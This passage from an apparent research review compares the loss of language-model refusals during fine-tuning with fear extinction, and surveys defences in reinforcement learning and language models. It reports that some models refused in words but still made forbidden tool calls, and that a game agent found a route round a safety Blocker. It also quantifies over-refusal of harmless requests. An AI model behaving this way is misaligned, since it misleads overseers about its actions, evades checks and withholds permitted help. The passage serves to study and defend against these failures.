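Guo and colleagues instead locate the damage in the model's last layers, where fine-tuning made refusals much more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But the final layer's activity determines almost everything about the next token, so copying it should restore the safe model's choice wherever the damage began.

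The two findings may still be compatible. A change near the input alters what every later layer receives, so its effect could be largest near the output. The experiments also used different models and different fine-tuning data. Freezing the lowest layers in one harmless fine-tuning run and the highest layers in another would show which layers need protection during this kind of fine-tuning.

### The return of suppressed images

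If safety training works like extinction, fine-tuning should bring back the particular behaviour that safety training suppressed, even when the new data contain no examples of it. Researchers can test this clearly in image generators, because they can choose what to suppress and then count how often it appears.

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator not to produce nudity, then fine-tuned it on up to 848 pictures of Pokémon. When both stages used LoRA, the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When both stages changed all the weights, it rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When safety training changed all the weights but fine-tuning used LoRA, it fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.9%, so fine-tuning doesn't always increase unsafe output.

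The timing also fits extinction. The model produced more unsafe images early in fine-tuning, before it had learned the cartoon style. If new learning had displaced the safety training, the two changes should have happened closer together.

A second image generator, FLUX.1, added artists' signatures more often after fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures, even though those pictures had no signatures. When prompts asked for a signature, it included one in 3% of images before fine-tuning and 25% afterwards. Kim and colleagues could only presume that earlier training had suppressed signatures, because FLUX.1's developers have not published how they trained it.

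To see what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers subtracted the fine-tuning weight changes from the original generator, which had no safety training. This reduced nudity in their sample images even when the prompt asked for it, so fine-tuning had partly reversed the changes made by safety training. When Kim and colleagues removed the safety component during fine-tuning and put it back afterwards, harmful content did not return in this way.

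As in extinction, the original behaviour survived the safety training and could return without new examples. But when a rat's fear returns in a new room, which is called renewal, its memory of extinction stays intact, and the rat becomes calm again when it goes back to the extinction room. Fine-tuning a generator weakens the suppression itself. A closer parallel is the theory that inhibitory associations fade faster than the fear they hold back. Refusal in language models also seems to act like an inhibition that later training can erode, so that the older habit of answering returns.

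By contrast, the broad misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein studied appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. It looks more like something the models learned from the flawed code than a suppressed tendency being released, although models that behaved better at the start also deteriorated more.

Ordinary quality checks may miss the return of suppressed content. *SPQR* (2025), a set of tests for image generators, found that harmful content could reappear after harmless fine-tuning even as image quality and faithfulness to the prompt held steady or improved.

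### Refusals that fail outside the chat window

Extinguished fear returns in a new room even if nothing has happened to the animal in the meantime. If refusal works like extinction, it should also fail in settings unlike those of safety training, even before any fine-tuning. Agentic use, in which a model acts through tools such as databases and file systems, is a natural place to test this because many refusals come from conversational training, where the model only writes text.

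*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' responses to the same prompts in text alone and with tools they could run. Models that refused the prompts in text broke the rules substantially more often when they had tools. This is a close match for renewal, because the prompt, which serves as the signal, stays the same and only the context changes.

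Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 in simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company and a law firm. Every model sometimes refused a request in words but also made the forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times across the six models when their instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. The researchers scored the text after the tool calls had finished, so in some of these cases the model may have looked up private data and then declined to share it, which is a less complete failure.

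The wording of the instructions changed how often the models avoided forbidden calls, by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Context clearly matters, but unlike a change of room for a rat, these instructions also told the models how to behave.

A model can also fail in a new setting because it never learned what to do there. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open-weight models on 144 simulated tasks. All of them scored poorly on safety despite their developers' safety training. But most of the requests were legitimate and called for caution, such as asking a user for a missing drug dose before changing a prescription. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has had little practice at this, so its mistakes may not mean that behavior suppressed by safety training has returned.

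The same doubt applies more weakly to the forbidden tool calls, since a model may have learned to write refusals without learning to withhold actions. A better test of renewal would train the same refusals in chat alone, in tool use alone, and in both, then test all three models in a third setting. If refusal depends on context as extinction does, the model trained in both settings should refuse most reliably in the third, just as rats' fear returns less in a new room after extinction in several rooms. But varied training could help even if refusal doesn't resemble extinction, so it would be more informative to measure whether harmful compliance carries over to the new setting better than refusal does after equal amounts of training.

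### Where the comparison breaks down

Spontaneous recovery, the return of extinguished fear with time, has no direct counterpart in a model whose weights are frozen. After a month unused, the model gives the same probabilities for the same input. A long conversation or a new date in the prompt could change its behaviour, but that would be a change of context, as in renewal.

A model can also learn to refuse without experiencing any harm. A rat fears a tone because shocks have followed it, whereas a model in supervised safety training copies refusals and never encounters the consequences of answering. Preference-based training favours one reply over another, but the harm still never happens. A refusal may therefore not depend on any estimate of danger, unlike the avoidance a reinforcement learning agent learns from crashing.

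Perhaps the most important difference is that extinction repeatedly presents the warning signal without the aversive event, while harmless fine-tuning leaves out harmful requests altogether. The loss of refusals therefore can't be extinction. In the nearest animal experiment, rats still feared a tone after 16 months without hearing it, whereas models can lose most of their refusals in 25 updates, as networks with shared weights tend to.

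If the missing signal is what makes refusals vulnerable, safe behaviour should last longer when later training keeps presenting risky situations. Plaut's experiments come close to testing this. Four models first learned to act safely on half of the simulated tasks, and then trained for helpfulness on those same tasks. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

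A score of 0 means the second stage of training erased the safety gain from the first, and 1 means it did no damage. The average was 0.84 on tasks the models had not trained on. In the reverse order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, so a second stage could cause large changes.

Helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated across the recorded attempts, so the helpfulness data did not systematically favour unsafe actions. The helpfulness training may therefore have kept exposing the models to risky situations without teaching them to be reckless. But Plaut did not compare it with helpfulness training on risk-free tasks, and could not rule out that the training was ineffective. That comparison would show whether exposure to risky situations preserved the models' caution.

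## Separate danger memories for reinforcement learning agents

An agent can keep learning about a danger it no longer meets if its designers store the old examples separately and keep training it on them. Lipton and colleagues did this with a method called intrinsic fear, which trains a second network to recognise danger and penalises the agent for approaching it. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on a person's decisions and let it block dangerous actions. Both are older methods that used small networks in simple games, but robots and driving systems from 2025 and 2026 have similar components.

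### How intrinsic fear works

Intrinsic fear requires one piece of prior knowledge, which is how to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The method has four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its experience in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. After a catastrophe, it copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the fear radius. Earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer.
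3. After every turn, a separate network called the fear model trains on a batch of states. Half come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. The model's output F(s), between 0 and 1, is meant to be the probability that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe.
4. The agent multiplies this output by a constant, the fear factor λ, and subtracts the result from its Q-learning target.

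The new target is

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

The agent never deletes anything from the danger buffer, which stays small because catastrophes are rare. An ordinary buffer eventually overwrites its old data, as happened to the data from the first parking task in Nolle and colleagues' experiment. In the earlier example of 100 crashes in a million steps, about one batch in 313 contained a crash. With a fear radius of 5, the same crashes add 500 states to the danger buffer, and every batch of 32 that the fear model trains on includes 16 of them.

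Suppose interference has raised the estimated value of a state near a cliff to 92, while a state farther back is worth 90. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.95, the target is 92.0 for a step toward the cliff and 90.1 for a step away, so an ordinary DQN would learn to approach the edge. If λ is 40 and F is 0.9 near the cliff and 0 farther back, the target for approaching drops by 36, to 56.0. The agent can learn this lower value from a harmless step, whereas an ordinary crash penalty enters the target only when the agent crashes.

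### What the penalty can cost

The penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it could make the agent give up reward from the original task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let ε be the probability that the best policy for the original task is in a danger state. The best policy under the penalty then earns at most λ × ε less per step, on average.

This follows because the penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λ × ε, and the policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as high as the original does with the penalty applied. Removing the penalty can only raise the new policy's score.

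If λ is 40 and the original best policy is in a danger state on one step in 10,000 (ε = 0.01%), the loss is at most 0.004 per step. At one step in 100, the limit rises to 0.4. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 per step, and the limit is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%. A large fear factor is therefore unsuitable for a robot that has to clean stairs, though it suits one that should stay away from them.

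The theorem also assumes that the fear model is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy under the penalty. It sets an upper limit on lost reward but not on the number of catastrophes. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model, which shrink as the model trains on more examples, but its guarantee is weak in practice. The limit on the error rate contains a factor of 3,200 multiplied by the model's VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the model can fit. For a VC dimension of 100, the limit falls below 100% only after more than 320,000 examples.

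### Results in the games

In Adventure Seeker, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. They used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40.

Cart-Pole needed a wider radius, and Lipton and colleagues settled on 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing agents, the fear model signalled danger only during the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the more successful agents, it often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, which could warn the agent of growing danger while it still had time to act.

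They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. This shows faster learning rather than better memory, because the ordinary DQN hadn't learned a skill that it could forget.

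In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the ordinary DQN but had about as many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. The fear factor in the Atari games was 0.5, so passing through five states that the fear model rated as certain danger would bring a total penalty of 2.5, compared with 200 in Adventure Seeker. An agent will still enter dangerous states if the reward outweighs the penalty.

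### Why replaying crashes was not enough

Replaying old crashes more often did not improve on the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent seems to need the idea of a danger zone around the catastrophe.

The way Q-learning spreads information supports this explanation. Extra training on a crash corrects the value of the last move. To learn that the pole was already in danger of falling 20 moves earlier, the agent must also replay the move before the last, then the one before that, and so on. Oversampling the crash does not make the agent replay those earlier moves more often. The fear model, by contrast, gets a danger label for all 20 states after a single crash.

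This suggests that a danger memory should contain the moves leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe. But Lipton and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, and intrinsic fear also adds a second network, a permanent buffer and an extra penalty. Oversampling the 20 moves before each crash, without a fear model, would show whether data on those moves alone are enough.

### A Blocker trained by a person

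Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, to stop an agent from taking dangerous actions, whereas intrinsic fear only changes what the agent learns. The Blocker learned from 4.5 hours in which a person watched the game in slow motion and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers set its threshold low enough that it should miss no catastrophes, even if it sometimes blocked safe actions. It then took over from the person for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

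Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting their own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes, so its protection did not depend on what the agent remembered.

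Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats a level where points are easy to earn. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

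Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At 0.0001, the agent would still die about 100 times in a million frames.

The Blocker failed because the agent had reached a position that looked different from most of the training examples, not because of forgetting. The game rewarded the agent for finding such positions. A permanent record of past catastrophes helps only if a classifier trained on it can recognise new ones.

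### The labour cost of rare examples

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person took about 0.8 seconds per observation, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and training the Blocker took 120 examples of these attempts. This comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

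Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting 120 examples for one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds at 0.8 seconds per observation (0.8 × 100,000 × 120), or about 110 days without a break.

When the agent attempts dangerous actions a tenth as often, collecting the same number of examples takes ten times as much work. Building a danger memory therefore takes the least work before the agent becomes careful, or in a simulation where catastrophes do no harm. Saunders and colleagues also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

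Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, the rate of asking can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a related rule, in which the agent acts alone in states similar to those it has already asked about and asks for help elsewhere. In Road Runner, this rule might have brought the person back when the agent reached the top corner, if the similarity measure treated the corner as new.

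Routine supervision of robots now takes much less human effort. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a USB plug. Their system learns when to take over from the robot's policy, and it reduced the human intervention rate to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method that relies on an operator's corrections. Average success rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. But the study measured task success, not rare catastrophes. The system also periodically withdraws its help to test how well the robot does alone, which would be risky near a serious danger.

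### Choosing how early to warn

The fear radius gives an agent time to act before harm occurs, much as the tone does for a rat. Recent methods show that a warning can come too early as well as too late.

Ju and colleagues trained a safety critic, a network that estimates whether the agent will stay safe, to predict falls in a four-legged robot. They drew 80% of its training examples from the unsafe buffer and compared several prediction horizons. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the system tended to become overcautious, which reduced reward and could lower the success rate.

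On flat ground, the critic gave warning about 30 steps before a failure, compared with 12 for an earlier predictor, SafeFall. It missed 8.0% of unsafe cases, compared with SafeFall's 16.8%, but raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe cases, compared with 1.6%. These error rates don't fit the reported overall accuracy of about 62% for both predictors, so the size of the tradeoff is uncertain.

Other systems test which states still leave time to act, instead of labelling a fixed number of states as dangerous. *SAC-Loco* (2025) stores the 150 steps before each failure of a walking robot, then restarts the robot from each stored state and records whether a recovery policy can save it. After a collision, the driving agent in *XMind* (2026) works backward through its recent decisions to find the last one where another action would have avoided the crash, and adds that moment to a permanent memory.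 Neither method would use the last five moves in Cart-Pole as examples of when to act, but both need a way to test what other actions would have done.

### Fear that spreads too far, or not far enough

Intrinsic fear resembles Mowrer's two-factor theory, because one process learns what is dangerous and another learns what to do about it. It also shares animal fear's tendency to overgeneralise, partly because half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous. An ideal model trained this way would give a state the score

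F = d / (d + s),

where d is the state's share of the danger buffer and s is its share of the safe buffer. Suppose that a kind of state makes up 1% of each. In the million-step example, this means 5 visits shortly before a crash and about 10,000 harmless ones, a risk of about 0.05%. The fear model's output is 0.5, which is 1,000 times too high.

Exaggerating a danger is reasonable when avoiding it does little harm, as when a rat freezes. But *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with failure penalties or safety constraints often overestimate risk and explore too little. To address this, the paper adds information about how many steps away an unsafe state is likely to be to what the agent observes.

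Under the same formula, the fear model's response can partly extinguish. If the agent keeps passing through those states unharmed until they make up 4% of the safe buffer, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It can't reach zero, because the dangerous examples stay in their own buffer. If the agent avoids the states, their share of the safe buffer stays low and the output stays high, much as successful avoidance can keep a rat's fear of a tone from fading.

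In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) train an agent with 38 short examples of approaching a fatal state. The examples stand in for a parent's warnings, so the agent doesn't have to die to learn. It receives a penalty whenever its last three views resemble these examples closely enough. A low threshold for this penalty made the agent extremely averse to risk. The researchers compare excessive fear in an agent to generalised anxiety disorder.

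The evidence for this comparison is thin. Episodes were longest with a middle threshold, averaging 135 steps compared with 129 for the low one, and no agent reached the goal regularly. A version that judged single views instead of sequences had a more serious problem because it penalised the agent constantly. Dying became the quickest way to end the penalty, and average episode length fell to 61 steps, from 115 with no fear. An agent therefore needs safe states where the penalty stops, much as a rat needs a safe side of the box.

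In Road Runner, the Blocker's response did not carry over to an unfamiliar corner of the screen, whereas rats feared a tone even in rooms where they had never heard it. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses the Blocker's problem by estimating both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is high or there is little evidence, a recovery policy takes control of the robot. The system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods, which typically respond only to predicted risk, but it does not guarantee safety.

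### Connecting the memory to behaviour

An agent can remember a task accurately and still lose the learned behaviour. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) found this in agents that learned a model of simple grid worlds. The model retained the information the old tasks required, but the actor, which chooses actions, stopped performing those tasks. The remedy was to keep retraining the actor on experience generated by the model.

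Intrinsic fear has a similar weakness. The fear model may still recognise a cliff after the agent has spent a long time elsewhere, but the Q-network's estimates near the cliff can drift. The penalty corrects them only when the network trains on steps near the danger, so the agent may have to enter the danger zone again before it turns back. A wide fear radius makes the agent more likely to survive this. The Blocker avoids the problem because it checks every action directly.

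Recent robots often use such direct checks. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a failure predictor and a recovery policy on demonstrations, then kept both fixed while they fine-tuned the task policy. In tests on a real robot, failures that required human help fell by 73.1%, and task performance rose by 11.3%. Keeping the predictor fixed protects it from forgetting, but also prevents it from learning about new dangers. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) uses a memory that can store new failures. Its driving system retrieves past failures similar to the current situation and briefly retrains its planner before acting.

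Agents still struggle to avoid dangers when their task changes. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a simulated robot arm had to avoid tipping a coffee mug while it learned one task after another. When the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, an agent trained with constrained policy optimization violated the rule about the mug much more often, although the rule was the same. Another method avoided this spike by subtracting the cost of violations from the reward and resisting changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. But it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for the first agent.

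Neither agent had a separate danger memory. The researchers could not reliably test general experience replay on this benchmark because replay ran out of computer memory. A permanent buffer that holds only the steps before each violation could be much smaller if violations are rare. Testing one on this benchmark would show whether it can preserve caution without such a large loss of performance.

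## Replay, distillation and weight constraints for fine-tuned language models

A developer can largely stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening a language model's refusals by mixing a few hundred safety examples into the new data. However, teaching the model the strongest protection against harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones. Other methods restrict how the weights change, with or without stored examples. Some researchers also try to build in safety while the model is still learning from general text.

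### Replaying refusals

The simplest method, supervised safety replay, stores harmful requests together with suitable refusals and trains on them alongside the new task:

loss = new-task loss + β × average of −log p(stored refusal | harmful request)

The constant β sets how much the stored examples count. In the earlier example, harmless training lowered the probability of a refusal from 0.95 to 0.27. The ordinary fine-tuning loss doesn't measure this drop, but the replay term rises from 0.05 to 1.31, so training pushes the probability back up.

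Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the scores, or logits, that the safe model gave to the possible next tokens. During fine-tuning, it penalises any departure from them:

loss = new-task loss + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

In the example, the stored scores are 5 for refusing and 2 for answering, and the new scores are 5 and 6, so the squared difference is 16. This method is a form of distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of another model, in this case its own earlier version.

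Supervised replay keeps raising the probability of refusal towards 1, even when it is already above 0.95, whereas DER stops changing the scores once they are back at 5 and 2. If the stored scores came from a model that gave answering the request a higher score than refusing, DER would preserve that ranking.

### Constraining the weights

Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) uses stored refusals to check each update instead of training on them directly. It computes one gradient g from the new task and another, g_safe, from the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would make the stored refusals less likely, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

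g ← g − (g · g_safe / |g_safe|²) × g_safe

With g = (3, −2) and g_safe = (0, 1), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). For a small enough step, the loss on those stored examples then stays the same.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) doesn't replay anything. It uses safety data once to estimate the importance F of each weight, then adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their safe values:

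penalty = (λ / 2) × sum of F × (current weight − safe weight)²

With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 adds 5 to the loss if its importance is 10 and 0.05 if its importance is 0.1.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data during fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues' version runs each of the user's examples through both the safe model and the model being trained, and penalises the squared difference between their last internal states. It protects refusals only indirectly, since harmless data contain no requests to refuse.

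Model merging happens after training. One method, MagMax, compares how far each weight had moved from its original value after safety training and after later task training, and keeps the larger change. If a weight was 0.3 above its original value after safety training but only 0.1 above it after task training, the merged model adds 0.3, multiplied by a scaling constant, to the original value.

### Six methods after harmless fine-tuning

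Alssum and colleagues first gave LLaMA2-7B their own safety training on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that resembled them. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school maths, film reviews or Python code. The methods that store safety examples kept 5% as many safety examples as there were new training examples, which was 250 for maths or reviews and 500 for code. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task.

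| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0%, 24.8 | 6.2%, 95.4 | 46.4%, 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5%, 22.0 | 0.7%, 94.4 | 0.5%, 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9%, 22.6 | 1.6%, 95.4 | 0.4%, 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7%, 20.4 | 2.1%, 94.5 | 4.3%, 18.9 |
| MagMax merging | 16.0%, 22.8 | 2.2%, 90.4 | 9.3%, 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8%, 23.8 | 1.6%, 92.2 | 8.7%, 8.5 |

DER and A-GEM almost eliminated harmful compliance and lost little performance on the new tasks. On the 500-problem maths test, DER and plain fine-tuning differed by 14 problems, which could be partly chance. Refresh Learning, another replay method, had even lower attack success rates but cut accuracy on film reviews to 87.3%.

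EWC protected refusals poorly after maths training, and the model trained with it also learned code badly. One possible reason for the poor protection is that EWC's importance estimates shrink as a model becomes more certain. With only two possible tokens, the importance of the gap between their scores is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing. This is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the most reliable refusals would get the least protection. A larger λ, which sets the strength of the EWC penalty, would compensate, but it would also restrict changes to the weights that the new task needs.

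LwF is the exception to the idea that a model must keep seeing harmful requests. It held attack success below 5% on all three tasks by keeping the model's internal states on ordinary inputs close to their old values. Roughly the opposite happened on the hill in the second section, where learning in the middle shifted the predictions at the cliff edge.

### When the new data contain harmful examples

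A user may deliberately or accidentally upload data that teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Because these data contradict the model's earlier safety training, they cause more than forgetting. When Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the maths data with harmful requests and answers, the attack success rate was 76.7% with plain fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER.

A-GEM probably did worse because it can only block conflicting updates. It can't restore refusals the model has already lost, while DER keeps pulling the scores back to their stored values. SafeInstr, which mixes ordinary safety examples into the data, fell between the two at 5.8%.

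With DER, attack success rose only to 4.8% when 30% of the data were harmful. LwF failed, with attack success of 55.6% at 20% harmful data and 59.9% at 30%. Its rate at 10% was 2.7%, but nearly all of its 10% figures on all three tasks are identical to those for clean data. The 10% figures may be a reporting error, so it is unclear how much harmful data LwF can withstand.

DER kept attack success low even with few stored examples. In the runs with 10% harmful data, or about 500 harmful examples, attack success was 2.3% with 250 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50.

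Replay relies on the model still being able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that this ability can survive in a model that has begun to comply with harmful requests. The paper's own method, SAFEHOLD, is designed for models that write code and reinforces refusal within the fine-tuning objective.

### Two signals inside replay

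Replay can teach a model new refusals or preserve its existing behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these effects in experiments on code, German news summaries and science questions. For each task, they added the same 500 stored examples to the 5,000 new ones. The stored examples consisted of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers.

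One version of the training used only supervised replay, another used only distillation from the original model, and a third used both. The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal rates come from the same difficult set of harmless requests as before.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
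|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay made Mistral much safer than it had been before fine-tuning, but also made it refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept both models close to their behavior before fine-tuning, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless ones.

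The combined method reduced the over-refusal from supervised replay on both models, but it lost some of the safety on Mistral. Its final attack success rate was below the original in all six task orders. On another set of harmful requests, however, Llama complied with 4.7% after combined replay, compared with 4.1% originally.

This seems to conflict with Alssum and colleagues' finding that distillation alone nearly eliminated harmful compliance. The difference probably comes from the model that supplied the stored scores. Alssum and colleagues had just trained theirs to refuse, whereas the original Mistral already complied with 52.1% of harmful requests. Distillation preserves safety well only if the developer has already made the model safe.

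The models learned the new tasks about equally well under every version. On Mistral, average code scores ranged from 53.2 to 54.1. A developer who measured only task performance would therefore miss the difference between a model that refuses 4% of difficult harmless requests and one that refuses 66%.

### Refusals that spread too far

Over-refusal resembles a rat's fear of a harmless tone that sounds like the one paired with shock. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to cues that a model learns in safety training. Harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrasings, and if these regularly precede a refusal, they start to trigger refusals on their own.

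This happens because gradients from different prompts overlap. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how much training on one prompt changes a model's output on another, and found an especially strong effect between toxic prompts and ones that only seem toxic. Over-refusal therefore appeared early in safety training. Because prompts share weights, a few hundred examples can protect against thousands of new harmful requests, but the same sharing also spreads refusals to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

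The mix of stored examples can make this worse. In the buffer that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, 70% of the suspicious-looking requests were harmful, but in ordinary use most such requests are probably innocent. Intrinsic fear had a similar problem because half of the examples its fear model learned from were dangerous.

When the researchers made the buffer half harmful and half harmless, over-refusal on Mistral with combined replay fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another, still far above the original 13.0%. The model also became somewhat less safe, with attack success rising from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

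Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are relative to difficult harmless ones. Compared with distillation, supervised replay on Mistral prevented 45.7 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added 48.3 mistaken refusals per 100 difficult harmless ones. If such harmless requests were ten times as common as harmful ones, each harmful answer prevented would come with about 11 mistaken refusals. That could be acceptable if the answers prevented were instructions for making a weapon, but not if they were only mildly rude. The harmless test requests were chosen to be difficult, so this figure overstates the number of mistaken refusals for ordinary requests.

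Other methods also increase over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues found that after maths training with 10% harmful data, models refused 14.4% of harmless look-alikes with DER and 1.3% with plain fine-tuning. With LwF they refused only 3.0%, but this figure comes from the doubtful runs with 10% harmful data. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, SafeLoRA, which projects weight changes onto directions associated with safety, lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

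### An internal measure that misses the difference

Judging a fine-tuned model by its internal activity would be easier than testing it on thousands of requests. Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in that activity. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. If fine-tuning left the direction unchanged, the model might still refuse harmful requests.

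Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the change in the direction is a poor guide to the attack success rate. They measured how similar the direction was before and after training, where 1 means identical. On Mistral, similarity was 0.976 after distillation, 0.737 after plain fine-tuning and 0.718 after supervised replay. Supervised replay changed the direction slightly more than plain fine-tuning did, but its attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 69.6% for plain fine-tuning.

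They also deleted the direction from the models' activity to see whether refusals depended on it. In Llama, this removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. The model trained with supervised replay evidently refused by some other mechanism, which could be a different direction or the same kind of direction at a layer the researchers didn't examine. One measurement can't establish what a model has kept, just as a rat's calm during a tone can't establish that its fear is gone.

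### Five updates in a row

A method that works for one round of fine-tuning may still lose a little safety each time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Their method combines several of the ideas above:

1. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in weight space that most affect safe responses. On average, about eight directions per layer captured 90% of the variation.
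2. It removes most of each task update that lies along those directions.
3. It penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
4. After each task, it tests the model on 200 other harmful requests and retrains it on safety examples if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

The table gives a combined safety score after each task, where higher is better. The original model scored 91.4.

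| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor lost about two points per task, so at that rate its score would be near 72 after ten tasks. This may be partly because its penalty compares the model with the version from just before the current task rather than with the original, so a small loss in one round becomes the standard for the next. The test after each task uses the original refusal rate, but it triggers retraining only after a noticeable drop.

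Projection produced most of the improvement. By itself it raised the safety score after three tasks from 43.6 to 79.6, but it lowered task performance by 4.4 points. Relaxing it in layers that matter less for safety recovered more than half of the lost performance and raised the safety score to 82.4. The penalty and the retraining added another 2.8 points. EWC scored only 52.1 after the same three tasks.

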